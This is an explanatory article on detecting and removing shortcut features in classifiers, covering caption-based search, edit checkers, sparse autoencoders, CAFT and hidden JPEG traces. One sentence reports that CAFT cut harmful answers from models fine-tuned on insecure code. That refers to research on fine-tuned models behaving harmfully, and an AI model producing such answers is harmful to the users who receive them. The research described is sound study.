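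A developer can accept or reject the suggested word, which isn't possible with methods that only upweight the errors. But a high score doesn't show that the word names a shortcut. "Flying" might score highly because birds in flight are small and blurred, and so harder to classify. Both methods also need the model to make some mistakes, and they can only identify what the captioning model or CLIP puts into words.

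Alavi's search for shortcuts adds an experiment to test each suspected shortcut. The search compares images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about with the training images it classifies correctly and most confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and CLIP scores how strongly each concept appears in them. A language model then merges the significant differences into hypotheses about the context and drops any that describe the object itself. Most of the decisions about what counts as a possible shortcut are made in this filtering step, which relies on the language model's existing knowledge of birds and backgrounds.

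The method turns each surviving hypothesis into two edits, one that removes the suspected feature and one that adds it. It accepts the hypothesis if editing the feature changes the network's confidence significantly more than a placebo edit, such as replacing one lake with another. The placebo is needed because almost any large edit changes the network's confidence if it was extremely confident about the original image. When Alavi instead compared against slight changes such as crops, the test wrongly accepted 10 of 30 placebos. It accepted none when compared against proper placebos, but Alavi chose this comparison after seeing the problem.

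Measuring changes in the network's confidence also works better than counting changed answers. When the photographs of cats and dogs contained eight redundant shortcuts, altering one rarely changed the network's answer, because the others outweighed it. A search that counted changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while one that measured confidence found all eight. The second search chose from a ready-made list of edits, so it tested the confidence measure but not the captions.

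The captions led to the correct shortcuts on most of the benchmarks. The search found the background on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars, and gender on CelebA. The table shows how much this helped when the method could use the edits supplied with the benchmark and when it had to generate its own. "Two shortcuts" is the version of Waterbirds with a watermark.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Benchmark's own edits | Generated edits |
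|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds, two shortcuts | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | – | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | – | 46.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |

With the benchmark's own edits, the method did better on Waterbirds than DFR with group labels (92.2%). But people who knew the shortcuts made those edits, and the language model only had to match its hypothesis to one item on a short list. The 80.0% result is a better guide to what a developer could expect. *Just Train Twice*, which Alavi lists among the methods that use group-labelled validation data, scored about the same (80.6%) in the same comparison.

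Generated edits usually left the bird intact but often failed to change the background. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check turned land into water or water into land. On CelebA, the search correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but the method did not help because no edit that changed gender survived. In one run, a later check rejected the gender edit and kept a beard edit and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, no edits survived, so the method returned the original network.

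### When the checker accepts a bad edit

Edits that swap the bird but keep the old label weaken the core feature, so automatic editing needs a checker that rejects them.

Alavi calculates how many such mistakes the additive rule for shortcuts can tolerate. Let p be how often the core feature agrees with the label and δ the share of accepted edits that reverse it. The core then agrees with the label only p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ of the time. It still outweighs all the untreated shortcuts together as long as

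$$\delta<\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

R is the combined strength of the untreated shortcuts in log-odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. If the core is 99% reliable and every shortcut has been treated, R is 0 and the limit is 50%. A single untreated shortcut that is 95% reliable lowers the limit to about 4%. A checker that is good enough when every shortcut has been found may therefore be far too lax when one has been missed.

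If the training data are otherwise free of noise, one bad edit can be enough to make a classifier ignore the core feature. Suppose the core feature has size 1 and the spurious feature has size 3, as in the toy case, and the spurious feature is left untreated. The ordinary positive examples are at (1, 3), and a bad edit adds a positive example at (−1, 3). The smallest weights that give both points a margin of at least 1 are (0, 1/3), which put no weight on the core feature. In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Weight decay restored some tolerance to bad edits because the classifier no longer had to fit every example.

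Image networks deteriorated more gradually, but a small share of faulty edits could still sharply reduce accuracy when only one shortcut was treated. On Waterbirds with two shortcuts, Alavi treated the background, left the watermark untreated, and replaced 5% of the edits with pictures in which the bird had been swapped. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The formula had predicted a tolerance of 10%. Alavi later corrected it for the shortage of waterbirds in the training data and got 3%, which fits the results, but this supports the formula less than a successful prediction would have.

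Penalizing a network for changing its answer after an edit can lower accuracy when some edits are bad. If an edit turns a mallard into a sparrow, the penalty teaches the network to treat the two birds as the same. With both shortcuts treated and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

Checking a sample of accepted edits by hand is the obvious precaution. It easily catches a kind of edit that is always wrong, such as the bird swap, which failed in all 50 cases examined. Low error rates are harder to rule out. If 50 edits contain no mistakes, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 5.8%. If the limit is 4%, each kind of edit needs a sample of more than 70 without a mistake.

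A second model used as the checker can accept edits it should reject. Alavi also tried a network that learned to generate edits, with CLIP as the checker. The network painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. With a perfect checker in place of CLIP, the network found almost no usable edits.

### Directions inside the network

All these methods work from the input, but a developer can also look for the shortcut among the network's internal features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second small network that rewrites a list of activations h as a combination of a few directions from a large stock:

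$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The second pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, so each input activates only a few of them. Each number in z has its own direction, a column of W_d, and a person can guess its meaning by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

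*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers ranked the classifier's internal features by their effect on the answer, read examples of each, and switched off those that concerned gender. The classifier then relied much more on profession. Because no training example contradicted the shortcut, the method depended on a person's judgement of which features to remove.

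Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the same idea during training. It is meant for language models that have already learned a lot and are about to be fine-tuned on a narrower task. Before fine-tuning, a person chooses directions that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the method removes those directions from the activations:

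$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of V are the chosen directions, made perpendicular and scaled to length 1. After training, the model runs without this step.

One way to find candidates for V is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder. The other is to compare the model's activations before and after a trial round of ordinary fine-tuning and take the directions along which the differences vary most. In both cases, someone inspects the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks the directions unrelated to the intended task.

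The toy case shows why this can work when the correlation is complete. If every positive example is at (1, 3), removing the second coordinate leaves (1, 0). Training can then reduce the loss only by changing the weight on the core feature, and a spurious weight that started at zero stays at zero. The researchers tested CAFT on multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious cue was present in all the fine-tuning data. Models tended to follow the cue after ordinary fine-tuning. CAFT moved them towards the intended rule, though how well it worked varied between tasks. In another test, CAFT reduced harmful answers from models fine-tuned on insecure code about tenfold.

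Complete correlation also makes the directions harder to interpret. If every waterbird in the available images is on water, the images that activate a direction most strongly will show both, and a person can't tell whether the direction represents the bird or the water. Images from other sources can settle this if they show one without the other. For language models, comparable examples are easier to find because ordinary text contains many of them. The shortcut may also be spread over directions that nobody selected for removal, and fine-tuning can still learn it from those.

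### Features that people cannot see

A person can judge only what a method shows or names. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels, which are hard to show. These include traces of the camera model, exposure time, resizing, and the quality setting used for JPEG compression. People tend to photograph and store different subjects differently. In a collection of 40 million captioned web images, for example, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

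The researchers tested whether vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, learn traces of JPEG compression as shortcuts. They assigned each of ImageNet's thousand classes one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings and recompressed a chosen share of its images that way. As the share rose, the JPEG settings became easier to identify from the networks' internal features and interfered more with recognising the object. When the share was high, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. A test set from the same source would therefore have given the highest scores to the networks that relied most on the shortcut.

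None of the methods for finding a shortcut seems well suited to such traces. They extend over the whole image, so a heatmap has no single region to highlight, and captions would probably omit them because captions describe what people see. A sparse autoencoder might isolate a direction for strong compression, but someone looking at the images that activate it would see no common subject, or might wrongly label the direction "football".

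Stojnić and colleagues had records of the traces they studied or had created them, so they could train simple classifiers to predict the camera or the compression settings from an encoder's output. These classifiers did much better than chance. A developer with the original files can do the same for any property recorded in them. This shows what information the encoder keeps, but not whether a classifier built on the encoder relies on it. Similarly, Zech and colleagues' hospital detector didn't prove that their pneumonia model used the hospital to make predictions.

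Reducing the encoders' sensitivity to the traces proved easier than seeing the traces. Training with blurred, greyscale and colour-shifted images greatly reduced sensitivity to both compression and camera traces. The researchers also added a layer to encoders that were already trained, and taught it to hide the JPEG settings using copies of ImageNet compressed in different ways. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces, including those of the camera, and the encoders recognised objects as well as before or slightly better.

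They say this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that treating one shortcut makes others worse, but the two results are probably compatible. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all affect fine pixel detail, so a layer that suppresses one trace is likely to suppress others, whereas a background and a fire hydrant share no such signal. Alavi found no such benefit when treating four artificial shortcuts and testing on four others. Treating a known shortcut can therefore also reduce reliance on ones nobody has identified, but a developer can't assume that an unknown shortcut is related to a known one.

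Whether a trace is spurious also depends on the task. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained with strong JPEG correlations were somewhat better than an ordinary network at detecting computer-generated images, a task for which fine pixel detail is useful evidence. If a record names the trace, people can judge whether it is spurious without seeing it, as JPEG quality clearly has nothing to do with whether a photograph shows football. They cannot judge a trace that is unrecorded and that nobody has thought of.
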